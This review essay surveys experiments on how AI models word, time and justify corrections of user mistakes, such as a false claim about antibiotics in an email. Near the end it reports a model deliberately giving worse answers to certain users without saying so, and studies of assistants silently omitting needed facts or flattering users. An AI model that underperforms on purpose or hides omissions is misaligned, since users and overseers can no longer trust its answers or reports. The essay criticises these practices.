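The evidence is clearest for written arguments. Recent AI models can argue more persuasively in writing than skilled people, mainly because they can supply more information in the time available. Labeling the source as AI gives no clear advantage and may be a disadvantage on health topics. It remains unclear whether a correction hurts less when it comes from a machine. A company doctor who checked an AI's explanation of antibiotics and then sent it to a manager might combine the fuller argument with the benefit of a human source, but these experiments did not test this.

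## Experiments on blunt, polite and questioning corrections

Developers can change how an assistant words a correction, but they can't give it the authority of a company doctor. An ideal experiment on wording would keep the facts the same and randomly vary only the manner. Few experiments do this, because a politer message often contains different information too.

### Orders, suggestions and slips of the tongue

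Cox and colleagues tested the manner of correction in imagined situations. Each participant read two short scenarios, one about their own life (diet, sleep or spending) and one about society (travel, water use or voting). In each scenario, the participant had decided to follow some good advice and was now about to go against it.

The conversation was largely scripted. The participant clicked a ready-made opening line, the chatbot asked what they had in mind, and they typed the intention that the scenario had given them. GPT-4o then replied in one or two sentences, in one of three styles:

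- Direct: "You should not buy a new larger television. You should save your money instead."
- Polite: "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal", followed by the suggestion of a salad or a veggie wrap.
- Verbal leakage, in which disapproval seems to slip out: "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle." A milder suggestion followed.

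Verbal leakage angered people about as much as the direct style did. The table shows the other results, with ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that the message threatened their freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Felt guilty | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Felt surprised | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Found the message persuasive | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
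| Described no effect on their plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Said they would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The last two rows come from written answers, which one researcher sorted without knowing who had seen which style. The remaining participants wavered. Each person gave two answers, but the statistical test treated them as coming from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Even the polite message scored below the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale.

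The "boring" in the paper's title comes mostly from participants' comments, since the survey had no boredom scale. People called the polite chatbot "bland" and "monotone", and one wrote, "I would probably just forget about it." However, the styles did not differ significantly in how much they made people stop and think or caught their attention. Boredom might matter more for an assistant that someone uses every day than for a chatbot they use twice.

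One person in the direct group wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct." This person showed reactance without disputing the facts. A survey that measured only whether people thought the chatbot was right would have counted this response as a success.

The comparison is seriously flawed as a test of tone because the researchers told the direct chatbot that it didn't need to give reasons, while the other two were free to add them. Some polite messages mentioned health or the environment. Cox and colleagues point out that participants complained about the style, not the lack of reasons, but an order can feel rude partly because it isn't explained.

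The experiment also concerned people's choices rather than factual errors, such as getting the price of a television wrong. "Antibiotics do not cure flu" is as blunt as "You should not send this email," but only the second gives the manager an order like the ones in the experiment.

Cox and colleagues cite a study by Carpenter and Pascual that compared direct requests, polite requests, and direct requests followed by a reminder that the person could refuse. The reminder made requests seem less threatening than either alternative and was associated with higher compliance.

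### Friendliness without agreement

Friendly assistants often agree with users too, so it is hard to tell whether people like the friendliness or the agreement. Experiments that give an AI a whole persona, such as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), can change tone and agreement together. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) varied them separately.

In one experiment, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o. The AI was either complimentary ("That's an excellent point!") or neutral. It also either presented both the benefits and the risks throughout or argued only for the participant's side once it knew their opinion. Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the AI seemed, from 1 to 7.

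| Perceived authenticity | Kept presenting both sides | Adopted the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

When the AI both complimented people and agreed with them, it looked like flattery, and one participant compared the AI to a "yes man". When it agreed without the compliments, people took the agreement as a sign that their arguments were good. Sun warns in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* that this quieter influence is "much harder to detect".

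The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the standard errors are too large for either row to be convincing by itself. The claim that trust followed the same pattern is based on a mediation analysis, a statistical model of whether the AI's behaviour affected trust by changing how authentic people found the AI. Since the researchers didn't randomly assign perceived authenticity, this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of trust between the four groups.

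Disagreement itself raised reactance, which averaged 2.75 when the AI kept to both sides and 2.09 when it adopted the user's side. Compliments made no significant difference to reactance, but participants barely noticed the difference in manner. They rated the complimentary AI 4.97 for warmth and similar qualities, and the neutral one 4.81. A friendly manner may therefore still soften disagreement if users notice it.

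Sun and Wang never had the AI correct a factual error, and presenting both sides of a factual question, such as whether antibiotics cure flu, would be misleading. Still, their results are the best lead on how to separate an assistant's manner from whether it agrees with the user. They suggest that an assistant can compliment the manager without seeming false, as long as it doesn't also concede the facts. One participant liked that the AI "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints".

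### Blunt and hedged corrections between people

An earlier experiment on human corrections did concern facts. For *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021), Martel, Mosleh and Rand recruited 2,228 Americans, showed them news headlines and asked which they would share on social media. The 1,589 who chose a false headline then imagined receiving a public reply from another user.

The reply began either "No way do I believe this article—it's definitely not true" or "I'm not sure about this article—it might not be true." It then linked to Snopes, a fact-checking website, and added either that Snopes called the headline false or that the headline came from a site that makes up stories.

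People found the hedged replies politer and less aggressive. But hedging made no significant difference to whether they would answer, how far they accepted or resisted the correction in their answers, or how accurate they now thought the headline was. Acceptance came closest to a significant difference and was slightly higher after hedged replies (p = 0.051).

The more detailed explanation made no significant difference either. Readers didn't find it more informative than the simple one, so this was a weak test of whether explanations help. Martel and colleagues warn that their estimates are too imprecise to show that style has no effect. They cite a study by Bode, Vraga and Tully in which tone, even when uncivil, made little difference to onlookers' false beliefs about non-political topics.

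The hedge applied only to the writer's own opinion. Both versions ended with the same verdict from Snopes, so a reader who saw "I'm not sure" still learned that a fact-checker had called the story false. This supports corrections that hedge the writer's opinion but state the evidence clearly. It provides little evidence about corrections that are vague throughout.

The missing reasons may partly explain why manner seemed to matter so much more to Cox and colleagues' participants. People may also mind bluntness more when someone tells them what to do than when someone tells them what is true. Reactance theory would predict this, because an order threatens a person's freedom more obviously than a fact does. The manager's email involves both, since the fact about antibiotics implies that the line should be removed. In Costello and colleagues' trial, telling people to expect a debate made little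 difference, but that changed their expectations, not the AI's wording.

### Politeness when the AI is wrong

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found some evidence that people are less likely to accept an AI's mistakes when it is polite, although the reverse might be expected if politeness makes people less resistant. They gave 196 students a hard quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions. Of these students, 68 had help from a neutral chatbot and 52 from a polite one that used phrases such as "with respect". The students did not know that the chatbot's answers were scripted and that 9 of the 30 were false.

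Pak and colleagues report that students chose a polite chatbot's false answers 20% of the time and a neutral chatbot's 25% of the time. These figures appear to be shares of all 30 questions, because the polite group's quiz score of 69% would otherwise be impossible. If so, students chose about two thirds of the polite chatbot's false answers and five sixths of the neutral chatbot's. Both groups accepted correct answers about equally often. The researchers also calculated how well students told true answers from false ones and how cautious they were, but those scores seem to use the same percentages and may need recalculating.

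Students who had the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding but did not trust the chatbot significantly less. Pak and colleagues suggest that the polite wording attracted more attention. It may also have hinted that the chatbot's false statements were wrong. For example, one about who designed Hearst Castle ended by saying that the supposed architect's role "warrants polite further inquiry".

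Earlier research on politeness in automated systems had mixed results, and in one study people performed better with less polite automation. A quiz also differs from a correction, because the students hadn't told the chatbot what they believed. Still, if the result applies to corrections, politeness would make the manager examine the claim about antibiotics a little more carefully, which does no harm when the claim is true.

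### Asking instead of telling

The gentlest approach is to ask questions and assert nothing. In street epistemology, a questioner asks people how they came to hold a belief and what would change their minds. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a GPT-4 chatbot called Chip that asked one question at a time. They instructed it never to praise or evaluate an answer, and it offered no facts or opinions.

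The researchers recruited 2,036 Americans and selected people who rated their agreement with a conspiracy theory at 6 or more out of 10. Some talked to Chip. Others used no AI and wrote down either their reservations about the theory or their reasons for believing it. Belief fell significantly in all of these groups, with no significant differences between them.

Oddly, belief also fell among people who had just listed the reasons in its favour. Writing the reasons down may have shown them how few they had, but the researchers had also picked people with high ratings, which tend to drop on a second measurement anyway. Without an untreated group to measure that drop, the experiment can't show that Chip's questions changed anyone's mind.

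Another group wrote down reservations about ordinary food claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief fell about as much. If reflection weakens beliefs, it may weaken true ones too, which is a drawback for an assistant meant to make people more accurate. Meyer and colleagues also found no significant change among the people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere.

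Chip never told people they were wrong, so strictly speaking it didn't correct anyone. One participant, who thought the financier Jeffrey Epstein was murdered to protect his associates, said they would accept the official account "if I was given proof that couldn't be denied". A chatbot with facts could have followed this up, but Chip moved on to its next question. Asking questions before a correction would probably work better than asking questions alone, though the experiment didn't test that combination.

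### Does softening hide the correction?

The main objection to gentle wording is that people may not notice the correction. This risk is real, since some people in Costello and colleagues' trial thought the AI had agreed with them.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by asking people which side they thought the AI had taken. The 304 American participants each judged 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions, before and after reading an AI's response. The response was short or detailed, and its tone was hedged ("it might be"), neutral or confident ("undoubtedly"). The AI always answered correctly on the factual claims.

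People moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of all cases. The figure fell to 12.2% when the researchers used the position that people thought the AI had taken. Many of those who seemed to defy the AI had therefore misunderstood it. People moved against the AI more often after hedged responses.

Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed beliefs most. Confident ones also moved people's ratings towards the AI, but were less effective at getting them to switch sides. It may be best to state the facts without phrases like "I'm not sure" or "without a doubt".

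These results don't prove that hedges cause misunderstanding. In the factual task, the AI answered a related question, such as where the 2016 Olympics took place, and people had to work out what the answer meant for the claim. Some of the confusion probably came from that step. Wu and colleagues also suggest that people may trust a hesitant AI less, and so discount a correction they understood. Most of the factual answers agreed with what the participant already thought, so they were not corrections.

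According to earlier research cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), hedged wording lowers people's trust, while confident wording raises it even for wrong answers. Hedging is meant to lower trust when the AI might be wrong, but it can also make people reject a true statement.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how hard it is to hedge the right messages. In one condition of a collaborative task, the researchers hedged only messages they knew were wrong, which helped people tell correct messages from wrong ones. In another, the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, and 13 of the 42 messages it hedged were correct. People accepted fewer of the hedged wrong messages (down 15.8 percentage points), but also fewer correct messages overall (down 18.4 points). Neither change was statistically significant, and the task didn't involve correcting beliefs.

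An assistant has no good reason to hedge about whether antibiotics work on flu, because the evidence is clear. It may well be unsure what the manager is trying to achieve, so it could hedge only about that and say "You may have a reason for including this line, but antibiotics don't work on flu."

### The flu email in each style

The table applies these experiments to the manager's email. The predictions are rough because none of the experiments tested an assistant that had been asked to write something false.

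| Style | What the assistant writes | What the evidence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Order | "You should not send this. Take out the antibiotics line." | The manager sees the objection but may resent it, and might keep the line out of spite |
| Blunt fact | "Antibiotics do not cure flu." | It seems less polite, but probably changes the belief about as well as a softer version with the same facts |
| Polite suggestion | "Have you considered writing about rest and fluids instead?" | Little anger, but the manager may never learn that the claim is false |
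| Verbal leakage | "So you're telling everyone something that's, um, not true. I mean, maybe check the antibiotics part?" | Some people enjoy it, but on average it annoys them about as much as an order |
| Compliment and fact | "It's thoughtful to warn people early. Antibiotics don't work on flu, though, because a virus causes it." | It should seem sincere, because the assistant doesn't give way |
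| Hedged fact | "I'm not sure, but antibiotics might not work on flu." | The manager may misread it or discount it |
| Hedged opinion, firm evidence | "I'd be wary of this line. Medical guidance says antibiotics don't work on flu." | It seems politer than the blunt version and probably works about as well |
| Question | "What makes you think antibiotics help with flu?" | It may raise doubts, but a busy manager could ignore it, and it supplies no answer |
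| Fact with freedom to refuse | "Antibiotics don't work on flu, so I'd cut that line, but it's your decision." | It should provoke less reactance than an order while keeping the fact clear |

The polite suggestion is the riskiest of the pleasant options. It did best in Cox and colleagues' experiment, but their participants already knew the advice they were about to go against, so a hint was enough to remind them. A manager who believes that antibiotics cure flu doesn't already know the right advice, and could add the line about rest and fluids while keeping the one about antibiotics.

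A fair test would give real users corrections that state the same fact and the same reason, and vary only the manner. It would then record what the users sent and ask them which sentence the assistant had objected to.

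## Experiments on correcting before, during or after the task

Whatever its tone, the sentence "Antibiotics don't work on flu" can reach the manager at different moments, and each has a cost.

| When the correction comes | In the case of the email | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | The assistant raises the problem and waits for an answer | The manager has to stop and reply, perhaps over something trivial |
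| During the work | The draft has a bracketed note beside the false sentence | The note breaks up the email, and the manager has to delete it before sending |
| After the work | A warning follows the finished email | The manager may copy the email without reading on, or have to redo it |
| Days later | The assistant returns to the subject in another conversation | Staff have already read the false claim |

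Researchers measure "before" and "after" from different events. A correction can come before people hear a false claim, before they make up their minds about it, or before they act on it. The manager already believes the claim about antibiotics but has not sent the email, so a correction at the top of the assistant's reply comes after the belief and before the action.

### Fact-checks before and after a headline

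In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues tested how the timing of corrections affects what people remember. Participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from 1 to 4. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags. They ran two nearly identical experiments, with 2,683 participants in total.

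Tags shown after the headline reduced misclassification a week later by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside it. Tags shown before the headline increased misclassification by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced it by 5.7% in the other. These appear to be percentages of the control group's errors, so if the control group misjudged 40 headlines in every 100, people who saw the tags afterwards would misjudge about 30.

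Brashier and colleagues think the late tags worked as feedback. Someone who has just rated a headline has made a guess, and learns from the tag whether it was right. Earlier research on learning found that people remember feedback better when it surprises them, such as when they were confident and wrong. People who see the tag first have no guess to compare it with, and may not bother to think about the headline.

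The result also counts against the idea that misinformation persists because people refuse to revise a belief once they hold it. If that were the reason, early tags should have worked best, since people would not yet have had a belief to revise. But the researchers varied only the timing of the tags, not how surprising they were, so the feedback explanation is still an inference.

The two main percentages combine true and false headlines, and most of the gap between them came from the true ones. On false headlines, which are closer to the manager's claim, late tags reduced belief by 0.12 points on the four-point scale and simultaneous tags reduced it by 0.08, a difference that was not statistically significant. Early tags did not significantly reduce belief in false headlines. The experiments are therefore better evidence against correcting people before they see a claim than for waiting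 until they have finished reading it.

No direct replication seems to have appeared. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* provides some indirect support, as it summarises earlier research as suggesting that refutations work better than advance warnings. However, a refutation usually also contains an explanation, so timing may not be the only reason.

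Advance training differs from an advance tag. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which teaching people about manipulation techniques made them better at telling reliable from unreliable information. *The Landscape of User-centered Misinformation Interventions* (2023), a review that excluded such training, found that most of the interventions it covered act while people are looking at the misinformation.

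### Warnings before a wrong move

A block-stacking experiment seems to favour early correction. In *TRAFA*, Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) showed 20 people a sequence of seven colours for one second and asked them to stack Duplo blocks in that order. A camera followed their hands, and software predicted their movements about a second ahead. Predictive feedback warned people with a sound, a red screen or both when they were about to place the wrong block. Reactive feedback gave the same warning after they had placed it. Everyone also did the task without feedback.

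| Average result | Predictive | Reactive | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with no wrong placement | 65% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Edits needed to fix the sequence placed | 0.74 | 2.06 | 2.70 |
| Correct blocks per minute | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Seconds per trial | 46.9 | 47.1 | 33.1 |
| Warnings per trial | 2.5 | 2.3 | none |

The rise from 15% to 65% depends partly on the definition of success. A trial counted as a failure if the person placed one block wrong, even if they corrected it immediately. A reactive warning always came after that first mistake, so it could not prevent the trial from counting as a failure. The number of edits is a fairer measure because it also reflects how many mistakes people avoided later in the trial. On this measure, reactive feedback did somewhat better than no feedback, and predictive feedback was still clearly the best.

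The warnings also told people which colour came next, so someone who had forgotten the sequence could get the answer by reaching for a wrong block. The researchers did not test whether people could repeat the sequence afterwards, so the high success rate shows that timely warnings prevented errors, but not that anybody learned the order.

Most participants didn't seem to mind the early warnings. Twelve preferred predictive feedback, seven preferred reactive feedback and one preferred none. The software also gave few false alarms. On test recordings, it predicted which block someone would place next with 99% accuracy. An assistant that often stopped the manager over true claims would probably be less popular.

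### Remembering a fact and preventing an error

These results need not conflict, because Brashier and colleagues measured memory for a fact, whereas Mokhtar and colleagues measured whether an error happened. Misjudging a headline on the first day did no harm and gave participants a guess to learn from, but in the block task the wrong placement was itself the harm.

Both outcomes matter for the flu email. If the correction arrives after the manager sends it, the manager may remember the correction well, but the staff will already have read that antibiotics cure flu. The staff won't see the claim this time if the assistant only stops the false sentence from going out, but the manager may repeat it next winter.

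A correction before the email goes out could achieve both. The manager stated a belief by asking for the email, much as a participant does by rating a headline, so the correction can still work as feedback. The comparison is imperfect because the manager may have typed the line about antibiotics without thinking. Brashier and colleagues note that people who scroll through news without judging it may form weaker first impressions, which would make late corrections less useful.

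Writing the false email before giving the correction could also make the manager's false belief harder to correct. According to the review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a false belief can become entrenched when people explain to themselves why it is true or imagine what follows from it. A persuasive draft about antibiotics gives the manager some of these explanations and consequences just before the correction. However, the review is about people's own explanations, and reading an AI's draft may have a weaker effect.

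### Choosing the moment in live tasks

It is easy to tell when a mistake is coming if blocks have a fixed order. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found this harder in ordinary tasks. In *FLUID*, they studied 115 recorded sessions in which one person guided another through a physical task by video. For each piece of unprompted guidance, they marked when the first sign of a need appeared, when there was enough evidence to speak, and when speaking would no longer be useful.

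The right moment to speak depended heavily on the situation. In one set of recordings, the learners had a recipe and mostly worked at their own pace, and the instructor needed to speak after only 12.9% of completed steps. In the other, the learners relied on their instructor, who needed to speak after 65.9% of completed steps. A rule such as "comment after every step" would therefore suit the second group but annoy the first.

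The researchers then gave AI models the same recordings and scored the necessary guidance from 0 to 1. Guidance scored highest if it was correct and came as soon as there was enough evidence, and zero if it was missing or came outside the useful period. On unprompted guidance, every AI system scored below 0.07, while the human instructors scored above 0.88. The humans had an advantage because the researchers based the useful periods on what those same instructors said. Still, when the researchers told Google's Gemini 3.8 Live when to speak, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.26, so choosing the moment was a large part of its difficulty. The models never guided anyone live, so the test can't show how people would have reacted.

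*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) tested help on live users. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions while a skin sensor and their mouse movements gave signs of mental strain. When the signs were strong enough, a pop-up offered to explain any part of the question. In one version, the system learned from each answer. For example, if someone got a question wrong without help, it offered help sooner on later questions. In the comparison versions, it adjusted in the wrong direction or at random.

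Well-timed help raised accuracy from 41% to 62% and reduced the share of cases in which someone needed help but the system didn't offer it from 50.9% to 22.9%. The accuracy gain may therefore come partly from people getting more of the help they needed, not just from better timing. The system offered explanations to people who were struggling, so it would miss someone who confidently believes that antibiotics cure flu, because that person shows no strain for a sensor to detect.

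### Interrupting programmers

Programmers have more experience than most people of AI that speaks up uninvited. In a five-day field study, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional developers an assistant that offered to improve their code at three moments. Across 229 offers, the developers responded as follows:

- After they had committed their changes, meaning that they had saved a finished piece of work to the project's history, they opened 52% of the offers.
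- After they had given the AI an unclear instruction, they opened 46%, dismissed 23% and ignored the rest.
- After they had rejected an edit by the AI, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

The unclear instruction is the case most like the flu email, because the assistant found a problem in the request itself. There were only 35 such offers, too few to show that they did worse than offers after a commit. The researchers also did not randomly assign when the offers appeared, and the offers differed in content. A developer who has just rejected an edit may dismiss the next offer because the AI has been unhelpful rather than because of the timing.

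Opening an offer also doesn't mean accepting the correction. Only 27% of the developers rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them.

Other studies of programmers support stepping in at natural breaks. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 occasions when an AI stepped in unprompted. Programmers engaged with it on 53.3%, ignored it on 34.7% and found it disruptive on 12.1%. Breaks between subtasks generally worked best, but stepping in after every completed block of code produced too many messages. In *Need Help?* (2024), programmers generally preferred a proactive assistant to an ordinary chat assistant, except for the version that made suggestions most often. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites earlier research in which developers often dismissed aggressively timed suggestions without reading them.

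*AI Watchdog* cites a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded warnings more often when the warnings interrupted their main task. They disregarded the same warnings substantially less often when they saw them at a calmer moment.

Developers can usually still change committed code before anyone uses it, so a comment after a commit often arrives in time to prevent harm. The equivalent moment for the manager is after reading the draft and before sending it, so this doesn't mean an assistant should wait until the manager has finished. An assistant built into the email program could detect that moment, but one in a separate chat window can't.

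### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

Another group of experiments varies whether people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned trainee teachers in China to judge classroom scenarios before or after reading an AI's recommendation. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and both had to match an expert panel's answer to be correct. Half the recommendations were deliberately misleading.

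| Final answers | Judged first | Saw the AI's advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first protected people from bad advice and did not significantly lower their odds of a correct answer when the advice was good. But the estimate for good advice is imprecise, and the reduction in those odds could have been as large as 40%.

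In two experiments on mock criminal cases, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) also found that wrong AI advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before reaching their own verdict. Their paper, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describes earlier work in which people judging the carbohydrates in a meal resisted wrong AI advice better if they had answered first.

A correction always follows a judgment, so the group that judged first in Yan's experiment also shows how often a correct AI changes the mind of someone who is wrong. When the advice was good, trainees moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 19.5% of cases, and 34.8% of their final answers were still wrong. At most 54.3% of their first answers were therefore wrong, and good advice corrected at least 36% of those.

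Experts can be much harder to persuade. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eight of them made their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's, and then changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. They were sometimes right to keep their answers, but the AI was more accurate overall (94%, compared with 90% for their final diagnoses). The 11 radiologists who saw the AI's diagnoses from the start agreed with them slightly more often, whether the AI was right or wrong.

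The difference between 36% and 5% may have little to do with timing. The trainees were still learning and received a written recommendation, whereas the radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and saw only the AI's verdict and confidence level. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, but leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or reinforce a wrong first answer. Yan's results suggest that it would help when the AI is wrong, but the radiologists' reluctance to revise suggests that people might also keep a wrong answer when the AI is right.

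### Placement within a chatbot's answer

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned whether a chatbot corrects a user's mistake before or after completing the request, so we don't have a direct test of whether a warning works better above or below the flu email.

Disclaimers are only weakly comparable to corrections, because a standard line such as "this is not medical advice" doesn't tell readers that anything is wrong. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short advisory texts with a general disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in plain or bold type, or no disclaimer. They rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Position made no significant difference, but people who had seen no disclaimer still gave an average rating of 3.12, so the question was evidently a poor measure of influence.

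Studies of language teaching come closer, because there the chatbot does correct people. *Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot* (Kamelabad, Turano and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate and delayed corrections of learners' English, and Rashidi Ranjbar (2025) did the same for spoken corrections from an AI tutor. Li, Ou and Lee point out that researchers define "immediate" and "delayed" differently, and that one line of research uses them to mean during and after a task. Learners also differ from the manager who only wants an email, because they expect corrections and want to improve.

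So far, only indirect evidence supports putting the correction above the draft. The manager has to scroll past it to reach the email, gets it before the claim can spread, and doesn't have to stop and answer a question. Waiting for an answer makes more sense when the mistake could hurt someone or would make the whole draft useless. For example, the assistant can easily write the rest of an email about flu that mentions antibiotics once, but a finished draft is wasted work if the email's only purpose is to send staff to the doctor for antibiotics.

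Corrections given days later are also untested in this setting. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a longer delay might improve memory, because delayed feedback sometimes works better than immediate feedback in learning experiments. By then, however, both the manager and the staff who read the email need the correction.

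## Experiments on adding reasons and alternatives

An assistant that corrects a user can also give reasons or offer an alternative. It can explain why antibiotics don't cure flu, offer the manager a different email, or write only the parts of the email that are true.

Most experiments on adding reasons and alternatives concern refusals, in which an assistant declines a request that looks harmful or breaks its rules. Some of the results should carry over to corrections, because a bare "no" leaves people without what they came for in both cases. But a person whose request is refused usually isn't wrong about anything, so these experiments measure how people felt and not whether a false belief changed. The reason given for a correction is also a fact the person can check, rather than a concern about harm or policy as in a refusal.

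The trials on election fraud and antisemitic theories showed that evidence reduces false beliefs more than a bare denial or warning does. It is less clear whether giving a reason makes a correction easier to accept, and what offering an alternative adds.

### A robot that won't block the exit

A refusal is most like the flu email when the person giving the order has missed something. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, asked staff at two US Navy centres to read about two warehouse robots. A worker tells each robot to put a pallet in a spot that happens to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot says "Okay" and blocks the exit. The other apologises, says this would violate safety regulations, and doesn't place the pallet.

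The 55 people in the analysis had more trust in the robot that explained its refusals. Their willingness to rely on it averaged 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.86 for the obedient robot (d = 0.98), though they rated it as somewhat less predictable. One of its biggest advantages was on "provides appropriate information", which suggests that the explanation mattered. But neither robot refused without giving a reason, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the refusal.

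It was also easy for the participants to accept the robot's refusal. They weren't the worker whose order it rejected, and they knew it was right because the story told them about the exit. The manager, by contrast, believes that the assistant is wrong. Briggs and Wasylyshyn didn't test unwarranted refusals, but they suspect that a robot that wrongly refused orders could end up less trusted than one that always obeys.

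### Five answers to a doubtful request

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared several kinds of refusal directly. They recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated answers to eight questions from a set of 20, which gave 3,840 ratings. The questions looked innocent, but the researchers told participants to imagine either a harmless or a harmful motive for asking. For "How do vaccines work?", the participant was either a medical student or someone writing a speech to claim falsely that vaccines are harmful. GPT-4o had written five kinds of answer in advance:

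- Direct refusal: "I can't answer that."
- Explained refusal, which also says why.
- Redirection, which declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance, which gives general information and leaves out the useful details without saying so.
- Full compliance.

The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, calculated from the effects in the paper.

| | Direct refusal | Explained refusal | Redirection | Partial compliance | Full compliance |
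|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.70 | 2.30 | 2.59 | 3.96 | 5.38 |
| Satisfied | 2.07 | 2.84 | 2.78 | 4.11 | 5.52 |
| Ethically appropriate | 3.60 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 5.34 | 5.96 |
| Open about what it disclosed | 2.72 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.41 | 5.35 |
| Frustrated | 5.15 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 3.41 | 2.30 |

Adding a reason made a refusal seem much more open but only a little more helpful. Redirection did about as well overall as an explained refusal. Partial compliance did far better than either. Compared with a full answer, it lowered helpfulness and raised frustration about 60% less than a direct refusal did.

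The refusals probably look worse here than they would after a plainly bad request, since "I can't answer that" is an absurd reply to a question about how vaccines work. The researchers also left out questions based on false assumptions, so nobody in the study made the manager's kind of mistake.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the user's motive hardly mattered. The type of answer explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, and motive explained 0.04%. But the figure for motive averages effects that cancel out. The terms of the paper's more detailed model add up to an appropriateness rating for direct refusal of about 4.1 when the motive was harmful and 3.1 when it was harmless. Full compliance went slightly the other way, from about 5.8 for a harmful motive to 6.1 for a harmless one.

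The paper's text says instead that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals. It bases this on individual terms in a model that can't separate their effects. The model treats whether an answer was "aligned" as a separate cause, even though motive and type of answer together determined it. The combined averages don't have this problem, and they suggest that people care whether they deserved the refusal. An honest manager would therefore probably react worse to a flat refusal than someone with harmful motives would.

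### Liking an answer that leaves something out

Partial compliance got good ratings even though the researchers told GPT-4o to be deliberately vague and not to state that it was refusing anything or that the answer had limits. People rated these answers at least as open about what they disclosed as refusals that gave a reason (4.41 versus 4.25).

Participants rated partial compliance 1.34 points below full compliance on how far the response did what they asked, so they noticed some difference. But the survey had no questions about what they thought was missing or whether they would look for it elsewhere.

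An assistant has good reason to withhold part of its answer when a request is dangerous, but when a request rests on a mistake, the part it leaves out may be the correction itself. If an assistant drops the antibiotics line from the email without comment, the manager might assume the assistant forgot it and type it back in.

Assistants leave out things people need. *IatroBench* (2026) put the same clinical questions to AI models as a patient and as a doctor. On critical steps where caution conflicted with what the patient needed, the models scored about 13 percentage points lower when the question came from a patient. A test that looked only for harmful statements would have missed this. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), assistants that had stored a user's preferences silently left out facts that mattered to a decision in 7% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Deciding what the answer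 had to say before applying the preferences restored much of the missing content. Both papers tested models, so they don't show how users would react to the omissions.

In June 2026, Anthropic revealed in the documentation for Claude Fable 5 that the model would silently give worse answers to people using it to develop advanced language models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, this conflicted with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't doing so. After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and it began visibly switching such requests to a weaker model.

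Some critics objected to the restriction itself, so the outcry wasn't only about secrecy. Still, Zheng and colleagues collected ratings before participants could learn what the answers had left out, and people might rate partial compliance much lower once they knew.

An assistant could write the true parts of the email and state which line it left out and why, instead of hiding the omission. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this version, the one that matters most for corrections.

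The nine AI models tested rarely used partial compliance, and the programs that score answers during training often ranked it lowest. Those models are now old. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in 2025, to give only the harmless content when a question could serve good or bad ends, and reported that this made the model more helpful.

### Which reasons people accept

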